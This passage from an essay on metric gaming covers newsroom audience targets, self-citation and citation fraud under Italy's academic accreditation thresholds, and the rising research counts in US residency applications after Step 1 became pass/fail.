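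A target for new subscriptions also doesn't measure what keeps people subscribed. In the same data, people read more of everything after they subscribed, and columns and entertainment made up a larger share of their reading. If people renew because of those articles, the writers get no credit for it.

Newsrooms may cut routine reporting whether they judge stories by views or by new subscribers. Ben-Menachem's interviewees described newsrooms that had cut brief updates on court cases, council meetings, robberies and nonfatal shootings because of audience figures. An investigative reporter said daily crime stories brought in neither views nor subscribers because local television covered the same events faster. Some of these cuts freed reporters for more useful work, but a resident who wants to know what happened at an ordinary council meeting may no longer find a report anywhere.

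Clicks still matter to publishers that sell subscriptions. Capozza and colleagues point out that many new subscribers come through social media and news aggregators, which rank stories by the attention they get. Some newsrooms therefore count both clicks and subscriptions, using popular stories to bring in new visitors and more distinctive ones to persuade them to pay. Since only one in five Americans pays for online news, a story that sells many subscriptions may still reach few of the people it concerns.

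### When pageviews are what the employer wants

A publisher funded by advertising could reply that for its business a pageview isn't a proxy. If advertisers pay a constant price per thousand views, the publisher with the most views earns the most ad revenue. The Kenyan site made more money from pay per click and kept the system, so it worked as far as short-term profit was concerned.

But even an employer may want more than short-term profit. The Kenyan site's founders wanted to provide high-quality local news and encourage people to take part in politics, but pay per click moved its writers away from local stories. Five months is also too short to show whether readers come to trust a site less. Views also differ in value. One editor told Ben-Menachem that pageviews cannot sustain a news organization, and Martin and colleagues found that the more traffic an article attracted, the smaller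 the share of its readers who subscribed when asked to pay.

Journalism's goal is accurate, independent reporting on things that matter. The Kenyan evidence is fairly reassuring, since editors saw no fall in accuracy or impartiality. But ratings of single articles don't show whether the coverage as a whole neglects a county's schools and hospitals.

When a reporter exposes a corrupt official, people who never read the paper also benefit, but neither traffic nor subscriptions measure that benefit. Martin and colleagues found that even the reporters who brought in the most subscription revenue didn't cover their own salaries. They estimate that a donor would have to pay about $11,000 for the paper to produce one more investigative article a year without losing money, and more for each one after the first few.

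Defenders of traffic targets say that editors used to decide what counts as news, and that clicks let readers decide instead. This is a reasonable objection to editors who ignore their audience, but it is weaker if people click on things they would not choose on reflection. The German readers who learned less from the headlines that attracted them may not have been getting what they wanted.

Christin's more practical argument for popular stories is that clickbait can pay for serious reporting. This gives a publisher a reason to want high traffic across the whole site, but not to set the same target for every journalist. At one newspaper in Ben-Menachem's study, a court reporter's two stories a week drew about 1,500 views in total. Managers decided this was too few and moved the reporter to a grant-funded beat. If they had judged only the site's total traffic, they could have kept the reporter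 on the court beat and let a more popular colleague make up the difference.

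## Citation counts and how they are inflated

Governments and universities use citation counts to help decide who may become a professor. Researchers write papers anyway, and adding one more reference takes almost no effort. Citations still look safer to reward than pageviews, because a citation requires somebody to write a paper that includes it, while a pageview takes one click.

### Citations as evidence of influence

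When researchers use a result from an earlier paper, they cite it in their list of references. Databases such as Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar count how often each author's papers are cited. The sociologist Robert Merton saw citations as credit to colleagues whose results a researcher had used. If that is why researchers cite, someone with many citations has influenced a lot of later work. Other sociologists, including Bruno Latour and Karin Knorr-Cetina, emphasised the rhetorical use of citations. A researcher may cite a famous paper to make an argument look well supported without having learned anything from it.

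*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) quotes a 2008 review of research on why scientists cite. The review found that some motives have nothing to do with science, but that motives are not so varied or random that citations stop being a reliable measure of impact. That conclusion is about citing in general, and researchers may cite differently once their own careers depend on the count.

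### The h-index

A researcher's total citation count can be misleading because one very popular paper may supply most of it. The h-index, named after the physicist Jorge Hirsch, reduces the influence of one highly cited paper. It is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each.

Suppose a researcher has written nine papers with the citations in the middle column below. Seven of them have at least five citations, but only four have at least six, so the h-index is 5. The researcher then writes two more papers, and each cites the fifth, sixth and seventh papers on the list.

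| Paper | Citations before | Citations after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 |
| Second | 14 | 14 |
| Third | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 7 | 7 |
| Fifth | 5 | 7 |
| Sixth | 5 | 7 |
| Seventh | 5 | 7 |
| Eighth | 2 | 2 |
| Ninth | 1 | 1 |
| **h-index** | **5** | **7** |

Six self-citations raise the total by 8%, from 73 to 79, and the h-index by 40%, from 5 to 7. If the most popular paper had instead gained 2,000 citations from strangers, the h-index would still be 5. The index is designed to limit the effect of one big success, but it also lets a researcher see exactly which papers need another citation or two. Reaching 8 would take ten more well-placed citations.

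A researcher can also build an h-index without any readers. If someone writes 20 papers and each one cites all the earlier ones, the first paper gets 19 citations, the second gets 18, and so on. Ten of the papers then have at least ten citations each, so the h-index is 10.

### Citation thresholds in Italy

A 2010 Italian law required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain a national accreditation first. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes the rules. In the sciences and engineering, the national evaluation agency, ANVUR, set thresholds for journal articles, citations and the h-index, and candidates had to pass two of the three. A committee of five then made the final decision. In the humanities and social sciences, the thresholds covered only publications.

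The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the rank, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two measures. The citation counts included self-citations. Members of the accreditation committees also had to pass thresholds, which gave some senior professors a reason to monitor their own scores.

ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round, so if existing professors raised their citation counts, the next candidates faced higher thresholds. Candidates who refused to add unnecessary self-citations were compared with a median that included people who had added them.

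According to Baccini and colleagues, Italy was the only country where rules based on indicators such as citation counts entirely governed key career steps. Elsewhere, these indicators usually have less formal influence. Abramo and colleagues note that funding agencies and tenure committees use citations in their decisions, and that some countries pay bonuses for highly cited articles.

### Self-citation

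Researchers often have to cite their own work because they are building on an earlier result, and leaving the reference out can look like self-plagiarism. A self-citation is illegitimate if the earlier paper contributes nothing to the new one, but nobody can tell this from a count. Studies of gaming therefore look for changes in self-citation after the rewards change.

The best comparison comes from a study of 886 Italian scientists between 2002 and 2014, which Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues summarize in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*. Accreditation took citations into account in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, while in applied economics it depended on publications. Self-citations rose significantly in the first three fields but not in applied economics.

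| Field and rank | Increase in self-citations | Extra self-citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering, assistant professors | 179% | 0.85 |
| Managerial engineering, associate professors | 91% | 0.63 |
| Managerial engineering, full professors | 43% | 0.55 |
| Psychiatry, assistant professors | 73% | 1.88 |
| Psychiatry, associate professors | 61% | 1.24 |
| Genetics, assistant professors | 33% | 0.75 |

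The comparison with economists makes it unlikely that a general change in Italian science caused the rise, but economics is only one field, and something else peculiar to it might explain the difference. In the three fields that counted citations, self-citations grew most among scientists whom others cited relatively little, as expected if people were trying to reach a threshold. The largest percentage increase reflects a low starting point of about half a self-citation per article. Still, an extra 0.85 self-citations per article adds up to 17 over 20 articles, and six were enough to raise the h-index by two in the example above.

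Abramo and colleagues studied more than 15,000 Italian professors and found a smaller effect. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the reform. The estimate adjusts for how many earlier papers each professor could cite, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. The increase appeared in every discipline and at every rank, with very few extreme cases, and its size depended on how much a professor stood to gain. Many professors seem to have cited themselves slightly more, and some may have become more careful about crediting their own earlier work when they used it.

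Removing self-citations from the count may not remove their whole effect. A 2007 study of Norwegian scientists by Fowler and Aksnes, quoted by Abramo and colleagues, estimated that each extra self-citation brought roughly one more citation from others after a year and roughly three after five years. Self-citation may draw attention to a researcher's work, but productive researchers probably cite themselves more and attract more citations anyway, so part of this relationship may not be causal.

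The definition of self-citation also matters for anyone who wants to punish it. Many databases count a self-citation whenever the citing and cited papers share any author, so a junior researcher whose co-author constantly cites their joint work appears to self-cite heavily too. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher with an apparent self-citation rate of 92%. When they checked by hand and counted only the researcher's own citations, the rate was below 25%. Nearly all of the researcher's papers had the same, much more prolific co-author.

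### Citation clubs and Italy's inward turn

Researchers can avoid a high self-citation rate by citing each other. Suppose five colleagues each write four papers a year, and every paper cites two papers by each of the other four. Each colleague gains 32 citations a year, none of them self-citations. Such a *citation club* is hard to distinguish from a small field, where specialists read and cite each other's work because few other people study the subject.

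Baccini and colleagues looked for citation clubs indirectly by measuring each country's *inwardness*, the share of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. This includes both self-citations and citations traded within a country. Using Scopus data for the eleven countries known as the G10, they found that Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers published in 2000 to 30.7% for those published in 2016, with most of the rise after 2008.

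| Country | Rise from 2000 to 2008, in percentage points | Rise from 2008 to 2016, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 1.2 | 4.0 |

International collaboration could produce such a rise without any gaming. If an Italian and a French researcher write a paper together, a later citation by any French or Italian author counts as a self-citation for both countries. But Italy's rate of collaboration stayed stable and was among the lowest in Europe, so collaboration doesn't explain the rise. Italian researchers might also have moved to narrower topics that few foreigners study. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but they point out that Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. Italian researchers in nearly all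 of science would have had to narrow their interests at about the same time, while researchers in other countries did not.

Growth in the number of papers is harder to dismiss as an explanation. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) describes earlier work in which a country's self-citation rate rises with the logarithm of its output, because its researchers have more domestic papers to cite. Inwardness could therefore rise without any change in citing habits if Italians published more or Scopus added more Italian journals. But Italians might have published more because of the reform, since one of its thresholds was for the number of articles.

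The study's cutoff date may also explain part of the increase in every country. Baccini and colleagues counted all citations up to September 2018, so papers from 2016 had only about two years to collect them. If compatriots tend to cite a paper sooner than foreigners do, inwardness will look higher for recent papers. This would not explain why Italy's inwardness rose between 2008 and 2016 by 4.7 points more than the average for the other ten countries and by 2.8 points more than Germany's.

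Italy's acceleration began with papers published slightly before the new rules of 2011. The rules could still have caused it, because a researcher who started to self-cite in 2011 would have cited papers from 2009 and 2010. Baccini and colleagues conclude by eliminating alternatives that gaming is the most likely cause. They did not observe anyone trading citations. The studies of individual professors support the self-citation part of their explanation, but the evidence for citation clubs remains indirect.

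D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, countered that the problem hardly affects leading scientists. Among the world's 106,368 most-cited scientists in 2017, they found that the 2,303 Italians cited themselves about as much as their counterparts in France, Germany and Japan. Yet 48 of the Italians, or 2.1%, cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% of scientists in the other five countries. D'Antuono and Ciavarella stress that these 48 are few and mostly near the bottom of the national rankings, which agrees with the finding by Seeber and colleagues that self-citation grew most among less-cited scientists. The world's most-cited scientists have little need to inflate their counts to pass a median.

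D'Antuono and Ciavarella also credit the evaluations with improving Italian research. Italy had 2,065 scientists on a list based on whole careers and 2,303 on a list for 2017 alone, while the other five countries had fewer on the second list than on the first. This is weak evidence, because the lists differ in more than the period they cover. Both also measure success in citations, so any citation trading among Italians could have helped them onto the lists, even with self-citations removed.

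In their later study of 50 countries, Baccini and Petrovich found that national self-citation had fallen in most of them, so the general growth of databases probably doesn't push it up everywhere. Twelve countries had unusual trends, including Italy, Indonesia, Iran, Egypt, Russia and Colombia. All twelve had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. Some of these trends could still come from changes in coverage. If Scopus added many Indonesian journals whose authors mostly cite other Indonesians, Indonesia's measured rate of self-citation would rise.

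The Italian studies are stronger evidence for the first half of Campbell's law, that pressure corrupts an indicator, than for the second half, that it also corrupts the work the indicator is meant to track. None of them measured whether Italian research got worse.

### Citations that reviewers and editors demand

Before accepting a paper, a journal editor usually asks other specialists to review it. A reviewer can use this position to ask the author to cite the reviewer's own work. Abramo and colleagues call such citations coercive when the cited work contributes nothing to the paper, and say that supervisors and reviewers of grant applications can obtain them too. An editor might ask for citations to the journal, which raise its *impact factor*, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles.

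Coercion is more serious than a citation club because only one side chooses it. An author who needs a publication for promotion has little reason to refuse, since adding two references takes a minute and a rejection can delay the paper by months. But some requests are justified, because editors choose reviewers who have worked on the subject, and the author may have missed a relevant paper by the reviewer.

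Large citation studies miss these cases because the person who benefits did not write the citing paper. The evidence is mostly in the reviewers' reports, which many journals keep confidential.

### Bought citations and fabricated papers

Google Scholar collects papers automatically from across the web, so people can create citations without persuading an editor to publish anything. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) planted false papers to see whether the service would detect manipulation. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the citation counts in researchers' profiles rose sharply.

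More than a decade later the method still worked, and AI had made the writing easier. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a scientist and uploaded 20 articles written by ChatGPT to three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. Google Scholar credited the references in these articles to the invented scientist. It also listed works that did not exist and added their citations to the scientist's total. Citations from one server remained even after the articles were gone, so a cheat could delete the evidence without losing the citations.

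If 20 fabricated papers each cite the same 20 works by one researcher, they give that researcher 400 citations and an h-index of at least 20. The experiment also suggests that a researcher could gain a citation to work they never wrote if an AI system accidentally invents a reference under their name and a careless author leaves it in a paper.

People can also buy papers from *paper mills*, businesses that write fake papers and sell them to customers who want to be listed as authors. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes these customers as people who presumably need publications urgently, often for promotion. A mill could also sell citations by adding references to one customer's work to the papers it writes for others. If it sold 100 papers and each cited ten papers by other customers, it would create 1,000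 citations that looked independent.

A 2025 study by Richardson and colleagues in PNAS examined this organised fraud. Singer's reply, *Confronting the inevitable* (2025), argues that fraud has become a business model and that AI is pushing the cost of another fake paper towards zero, while peer review remains expensive. If a mill can produce a manuscript in five minutes and two reviewers each spend four hours on it, one hour of fabrication takes up 96 hours of reviewers' time.

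Looking for AI-written prose is a poor way to find fraud, because researchers with sound papers may also have good reason to use AI, for example if they write poorly in English. Singer reports that Richardson and colleagues analysed networks, looking for signs such as implausible links between authors and editors. Better prose does not hide these links, so this approach may keep working as AI improves, although paper mills could evade it by spreading their papers across more editors and journals.

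### What indexers have changed

Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers. Clarivate starts from papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year, identifies their authors, and then excludes people whose records suggest misconduct or manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025) reports that exclusions rose from about 500 in 2022 to 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. The 2025 list named 6,868 people, so Clarivate excluded roughly one person for every three it named.

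Clarivate excludes people from its highly cited researcher list for reasons that include unusual levels of self-citation or citation within a group, papers retracted over integrity concerns, and implausibly large numbers of publications. In 2025 it excluded 432 people, most of them based in China, for publishing too much, according to Times Higher Education's *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). Clarivate also stopped counting highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before.

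Part of this fivefold rise over three years may come from better detection rather than more cheating. Clarivate had previously applied some checks by hand to particular regions or disciplines, and in 2025 it applied them to everyone.

Mathematicians publish relatively little and cite each other relatively rarely, so a small group of colleagues can push its members to the top of the citation rankings by citing one another. Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers in 2023, after one topic came to dominate the category and there was evidence of manipulation. It restored the category in 2025 with 65 researchers, after screening the papers in advance and comparing its choices with those of a separate algorithm that gives more weight to citations from better sources.

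Clarivate's 2026 list of highly cited researchers, published in November, names 6,802 people. *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) explains that the company keeps its exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming. Secrecy makes it harder for researchers to aim just below a limit on self-citation, but also to find out why they were left out, and Clarivate doesn't respond to requests to review individual cases. A national promotion system could hardly work this way, since unsuccessful candidates would expect reasons.

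Another approach is to publish more detail and let readers judge. In October, Ioannidis (2026) released the latest version of the database that D'Antuono and Ciavarella used, titled *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"*. It gives each scientist's figures with and without self-citations, citations to and from retracted papers, and the ratio of citations to citing papers. A researcher whose 400 citations come from 20 papers has a ratio of 20, but the ratio would be 1 if each citation came from a different paper. A high ratio can be innocent, for example when a long review covers the researcher's work, but it gives a committee reason to check where the citations came from.

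### How far citations can stand in for expert review

Reading every paper a country's universities produce takes thousands of hours, so governments have a strong reason to use citations instead if the results are similar. ANVUR's first two national research assessments, for 2004–2010 and 2011–2014, relied largely on citation-based formulas for articles and on expert reviewers for other work, such as books.

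Citation counts can match expert judgments of departments well even if they match judgments of individuals poorly, because many errors cancel out in an average. Suppose merit has a variance of 1 among researchers, with 0.2 from differences between departments and 0.8 from differences within them. Each researcher's citation score equals merit plus a random error with a variance of 3. The correlation between score and merit is then 0.5 for individuals. In a department of 25, averaging reduces the error variance to 3/25, or 0.12, while the variance of average merit is 0.2 + 0.8/25, or 0.232. The correlation for departments is √(0.232/0.352), or 0.81.

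| What the evaluators compare | Correlation between citation score and merit |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 0.50 |
| Departments of 25 | 0.81 |
| Departments of 100 | 0.93 |
| Departments of 25, if members share an error with a variance of 0.2 (out of the total of 3) | 0.65 |

If merit and error follow normal distributions, the better-cited of two 25-person departments is also the better department about four times in five. For two individual researchers, the better-cited one is the better researcher only about two times in three. A government could reasonably use citation counts to help divide money between departments, but a promotion committee that used them to choose between two people would often be wrong.

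The last row shows that averaging does not reduce errors that colleagues share. A department may score well because everyone works on a fashionable subject or because its members belong to a citation club. Averaging would also not help if departments did not differ in merit.

Experts make mistakes too, so low agreement with them doesn't prove that citations are the worse guide. If each reviewer's grades correlate at 0.7 with merit, and reviewers make independent errors, two reviewers' grades correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. An equally accurate citation count would also correlate at 0.49 with either reviewer's grades.

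Even if citation counts closely match expert judgments, the match may not last once a ministry uses it to justify a threshold, because researchers then have a new reason to raise their counts. The ministry would have to repeat the comparison, using experts who cannot see the citation figures.

### Whether thresholds curb favouritism

Italy adopted thresholds partly in response to complaints about cronyism, nepotism and a preference for local candidates in its universities, which Seeber and colleagues describe. A committee that wants to appoint a friend can always find something to praise, but it can't easily claim that a candidate with two cited papers has ten. Seeber and colleagues consider the complaints legitimate and recommend that metrics inform decisions without determining them, as do reform agreements such as DORA.

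A threshold prevents a committee from promoting someone with almost no record, and even a candidate who games the h-index has to write papers first. But the committee can still choose a friend over a better researcher if both meet the threshold. The threshold may still be worthwhile if promotions of people with almost no record were common before the reform and it excludes few good candidates.

Favouritism can also affect citation counts. A candidate with a powerful patron may receive citations from the patron's students and colleagues, while an equally good outsider has to wait for strangers to notice their work. To find out whether thresholds made Italian appointments fairer, researchers would need to compare people promoted before and after the reform using something other than citations, such as expert assessments of their anonymised papers.

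## Publication counts in the competition for medical training posts

American medical students who want to become neurosurgeons compete for a fixed number of training posts, so their records need to look better than their rivals'. Unlike Italian researchers, who can stop adding self-citations once they pass the thresholds for promotion, these students have no fixed point at which they can stop adding to their records.

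### How the match works

After medical school, American doctors spend several years training in one specialty, which is called *residency*. Students apply through an online form, the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs. Hospital programmes interview some applicants, and then applicants and programmes rank each other. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a non-profit organisation, uses an algorithm to assign applicants to posts based on these rankings.

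Some specialties are much harder to enter than others. The NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026) shows that 480 people put neurosurgery first that year, for 280 places. Among final-year students at US schools that award the MD degree, 101 of the 344 who preferred neurosurgery did not get it, compared with 8 of the 1,374 who preferred paediatrics. The 480 and the later figures for applicants per place cover all applicants, while the NRMP's other figures in this section cover only these MD students. "Unmatched" means that a student did not get their preferred specialty, though they may have got another.

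### How a licensing exam became a ranking tool

Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam covers basic science. A licensing board only needs to know whether a candidate passed, but until 2022 candidates also received a three-digit score. In a 2020 survey, programme directors cited this score more often than any other factor in choosing whom to interview, according to *Medical Students' Attitudes Towards Research Participation*. *PubMed-Indexed Productivity of Matched Orthopedic Surgery Applicants* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of orthopaedic programme directors used it to narrow down applications.

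The USMLE Step 1 score was convenient because, according to the NRMP's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2020), it was the only qualification available for every applicant in time for interviews. The pass mark was 194, but students who got their preferred specialty averaged 234, so applicants were mostly competing well above the level that licensing required.

Directors had another reason to use Step 1 scores. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* notes that low scores correlate with failure in later specialty exams, and that an accrediting body tracks how many of each programme's trainees pass those exams. The use of pass rates as a proxy for programme quality therefore encouraged directors to rely on Step 1 scores as a proxy for applicant quality.

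On 26 January 2022, Step 1 became pass/fail. The change was meant partly to encourage programmes to consider applicants more broadly and partly to reduce stress on students. It removed a score that programmes had used to rank applicants, but it did not create more places in neurosurgery.

### Why everyone runs and nobody gets ahead

Suppose Maya and Tom are equally good applicants for one post that each values at 10 units. An extra research project takes time and effort worth 2 units. If their records are equal, each has a 50% chance of getting the post. If only one does the project, that person's chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. Their expected gains, after subtracting 2 units for anyone who does the project, are as follows.

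| | Tom does no project | Tom does a project |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya does no project** | Maya 5, Tom 5 | Maya 2, Tom 6 |
| **Maya does a project** | Maya 6, Tom 2 | Maya 3, Tom 3 |

Whatever Tom does, the project raises Maya's chance by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 units to her, and she gives up only 2 units to do it. Tom is in the same position, so both do the project. Their odds are still even, but each ends up with 3 units instead of 5. If another project has the same terms, they will both do that one too. They will stop only when they would have to give up more for another project than the advantage is worth.

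The same game shows what may happen when an exam score disappears. Suppose directors had relied mostly on Step 1, so that an extra project raised a student's chance only from 50% to 60%. That increase is worth 1 unit, less than the effort the project requires, so neither student would do it. Without the score, directors give research more weight, the project becomes worth 3 units, and both students start one.

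The table covers only the two applicants. If each project were worth more than 2 units to patients, the race would do more good than harm. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Research Arms Race in Residency Selection*, a blog post critical of the race, considers this possibility. Its example is Jay McLean, a medical student who did a research project to prove himself worthy of training as a surgeon at Johns Hopkins. During the project he found the substance now called heparin, which doctors use to prevent blood clots. The blog post argues that good training posts will always be scarce, so the only choice is what applicants compete over, and research at least has a chance of helping someone else.

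But most student research is unlike McLean's. According to the same post, about a quarter of papers with medical student authors are never cited, and high-quality study designs have not become more common as the number of papers has grown. *Defusing the Neurosurgery Arms Race* (2026) adds that counting publications disadvantages students whose schools offer few research opportunities.

### What applicants report

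The NRMP asks applicants how many abstracts, presentations and publications they have listed. Until 2026 it asked for one combined total. The figures below are averages for neurosurgery. Those for 2022 are as quoted in *A First Look at the Research Landscape of the Neurosurgery Match* (Berglas, Liker and colleagues, 2025).

| Year of match | Research items, matched applicants | Research items, unmatched applicants |
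|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| 2022 | 25.5 | 11.7 |
| 2024 | 37.4 | 31.8 |

In 2020 and 2022, applicants who matched reported about twice as many items as those who didn't. By 2024 they reported only 18% more, and the average unmatched applicant reported more items than the average matched applicant had in 2022. This fits Strathern's observation that a measure becomes less useful for distinguishing between people once everyone is expected to do well on it.

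In 2026 the NRMP split the question into three.

| Neurosurgery, 2026 | Matched, mean | Matched, median | Unmatched, mean | Unmatched, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 13.3 | 9 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Presentations | 16.5 | 11 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Publications | 15.7 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 9 |

The three means for matched applicants add up to 45.5, but this total can't be compared with the earlier 37.4 because the questions are too different. Someone who has presented a study at a conference, published the abstract and then published the full paper now sees a separate box for each, and may enter the project three times where they previously counted it as one or two items. The new definitions could also lower the total, because an abstract now counts only if a conference accepted it and a peer-reviewed journal then published it.

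The medians are lower than the means because a few people report very large numbers. One unmatched neurosurgery applicant claimed 105 abstracts. Only 72 people in that group agreed to share their data, so that one answer accounts for about 1.5 of the group's average of 13.0. A student who compares their own record with the mean may feel further behind than they are.

Averages across all specialties can also wrongly suggest that research lowers a student's chances of matching. In the NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024), matched applicants reported more items than unmatched ones in every specialty except paediatrics, where hardly anyone went unmatched. Yet the average across all specialties was 10.0 items for matched applicants and 11.0 for unmatched ones, because so many of the unmatched had applied to specialties such as neurosurgery and orthopaedics, where applicants report a lot of research.

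### Reported items and papers that others can find

Applicants report all these counts themselves, and the NRMP does not verify them. According to the 2024 edition of its report, some programmes may check the publications of applicants they are interested in, but most programmes probably do not.

Patel and colleagues searched PubMed, a biomedical database, for papers by 1,441 orthopaedic residents. Residents who started in 2021, before the change to Step 1, had published an average of 1.97 papers before graduating from medical school, compared with 3.70 for those who started in 2024. The average number of first-author papers also roughly doubled, from 0.63 to 1.24.

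Matched orthopaedic applicants reported an average of 23.8 items in 2024, so about 15% were papers in PubMed. For the earlier group, Patel and colleagues calculate 12% from a reported average of 16.5 items. That average comes from the 2022 match, a year after this group applied, so the true share was probably a little higher.

PubMed doesn't list most posters and talks, so the low share does not mean that applicants lied. The rise was also not just padding, because students were publishing more papers. Papers in PubMed rose by 88%, while reported items rose by 44%, although papers made up only 1.7 of the 7.3 extra items.

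Verified counts also contain errors. *Verified Research Productivity Among Matched Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applicants* (Bozocea, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5.5 papers and a median of 3 for the same 2024 intake. The team assumed that its name-matching software had missed papers by some residents with zero counts, and gave those residents small positive counts. Without that adjustment the average is about 5.1, so most of the gap from the other team's 3.70 must come from whom the two teams included and how they searched.

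In neurosurgery, Berglas and colleagues traced 181 of the 241 people who matched in 2024. They had published a mean of 11.1 papers and a median of 8, compared with a median of 4 in earlier studies of both 2019 and 2021. The sample over-represented top programmes, which probably raised the mean. Applicants with more papers did not publish in less-cited journals. This is some evidence that quantity does not come at the expense of quality, although how often a journal is cited is only a proxy for the quality of its papers.

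### Misreported work

Some applicants list papers that do not exist or claim a higher place in the author list than they had. *Research Verification in the Application Review Process for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency* describes studies that found such misreporting among orthopaedic applicants in 1998–1999, 2005–2006 and 2016–2017, years before Step 1 changed. The Sheriff of Sodium cites a meta-analysis in which 20% of orthopaedic applicants had misrepresented their publications, and describes a market where people can buy a place in a paper's author list for $1,800.

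Papers listed as "submitted" are especially hard to check because no journal has published them yet. *The Outcomes of “Submitted” Publications From Applicants to Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Programs* examined 1,303 applications, 46% of which listed at least one such paper. The researchers could not verify about a third of the 1,636 papers. They found no trace of most of these, and the rest had appeared with different authorship from what the applicant had claimed. Many of the missing papers may have been honest work that journals rejected. But applicants get credit for submitted papers when they apply in September, and usually nobody checks later whether the papers were published.

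Misrepresentation of publications may be less common in other specialties. *Low Misrepresentation Rates of Scholarly Work in Otolaryngology-Head and Neck Surgery* reviewed applications to one ear, nose and throat programme in 2018–2019. It checked only work listed as published and peer-reviewed, which is the riskiest kind to invent because it is the easiest to look up.

### Whether early papers predict anything

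A long publication list would still be useful if it predicted who would become a researcher or a good doctor. In *Pre-Residency Research Engagement and Subsequent Publication Output Among Orthopaedic Surgery Applicants*, Setaro, London and colleagues (2026) followed people who applied to one programme in 2010. Neither the total number of research items on their applications nor the number of papers predicted how much they published over the next 15 years.

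Two other features predicted later publication, but only weakly. People who had given more presentations published more later, but this could easily be luck, because the researchers tested six correlations, and with that many tests there is about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant when none is real. People who had already published in one of the top 15 orthopaedic journals went on to write an average of 26.6 papers, compared with 16.7 for the others, but this explained only about 1% of the variation between people.

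The study may also have missed a real relationship, because it left out the 309 of 822 applicants who had no author profile in the Scopus database. Many of them had probably published little or nothing. Other research that Setaro and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that orthopaedic applicants who had at least two papers went on to publish more during residency, while a study of neurosurgeons found no link.

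There is even less evidence about clinical skill. In the American Medical Association (AMA) article *What ERAS application changes could mean for future Match cycles*, Murphy (2026) describes the evidence linking student research to clinical performance in residency as limited. Setaro and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between publications and performance among orthopaedic residents. Such studies include only applicants who were accepted, which tends to weaken any correlation. Whether exam scores predict how patients fare is a separate question, but a director who replaced Step 1 scores with publication counts had little reason to think the new measure was better.

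### Did the change to Step 1 cause the rise?

Research counts were rising long before 2022. In *Trends in the Main Residency Match From 2007 to 2020*, Van, White and colleagues (2024) found that the average number of research items per matched applicant, across all specialties, grew by 0.34 a year. Between 2020 and 2024 the average grew from 6.9 to 10.0, or nearly 0.8 a year.

Orthopaedics shows a similar acceleration. Al-Marrawi, Burmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Escalating Research Output After the USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Transition*, estimate growth of 1.3 items a year from 2014 to 2020 and 5.2 a year from 2022 to 2024. The later estimate seems too high, because they also report a 44% rise to 23.8 items over those two years, or about 3.7 a year. Patel and colleagues cite a forecast of 18.4 items for 2024, based on earlier trends. If that forecast was sound, the earlier trend would have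 produced only about a quarter of the rise since 2022.

The timing also fits, since most applicants in 2022 still had a Step 1 score, while only 13% of those in the NRMP's 2024 data reported one. But all of these studies compare people before and after the change, which affected every American medical student at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. In the same years, many medical schools also stopped grading their courses, which removed another way to stand out, and AI tools that help people write papers became widely available in late 2022.

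If scarce places drive applicants to publish more, publication counts should have risen most in the most competitive specialties. Comparing specialties comes closest to testing this. The NRMP's 2020 and 2024 editions give these figures.

| Specialty | Applicants per place, 2020 | Applicants per place, 2024 | Items per matched applicant, 2020 | Items per matched applicant, 2024 | Change in items |
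|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic surgery | 1.57 | 1.64 | 19.1 | 34.7 | +82% |
| Orthopaedics | 1.39 | 1.58 | 14.3 | 23.8 | +66% |
| Neurosurgery | 1.65 | 1.72 | 23.4 | 37.4 | +60% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 1.41 | 1.30 | 13.7 | 20.0 | +46% |
| Paediatrics | 1.05 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 6.4 | +31% |
| Vascular surgery | 1.63 | 1.39 | 10.5 | 12.8 | +22% |
| Radiation oncology | 0.88 | 0.99 | 18.3 | 15.9 | −13% |

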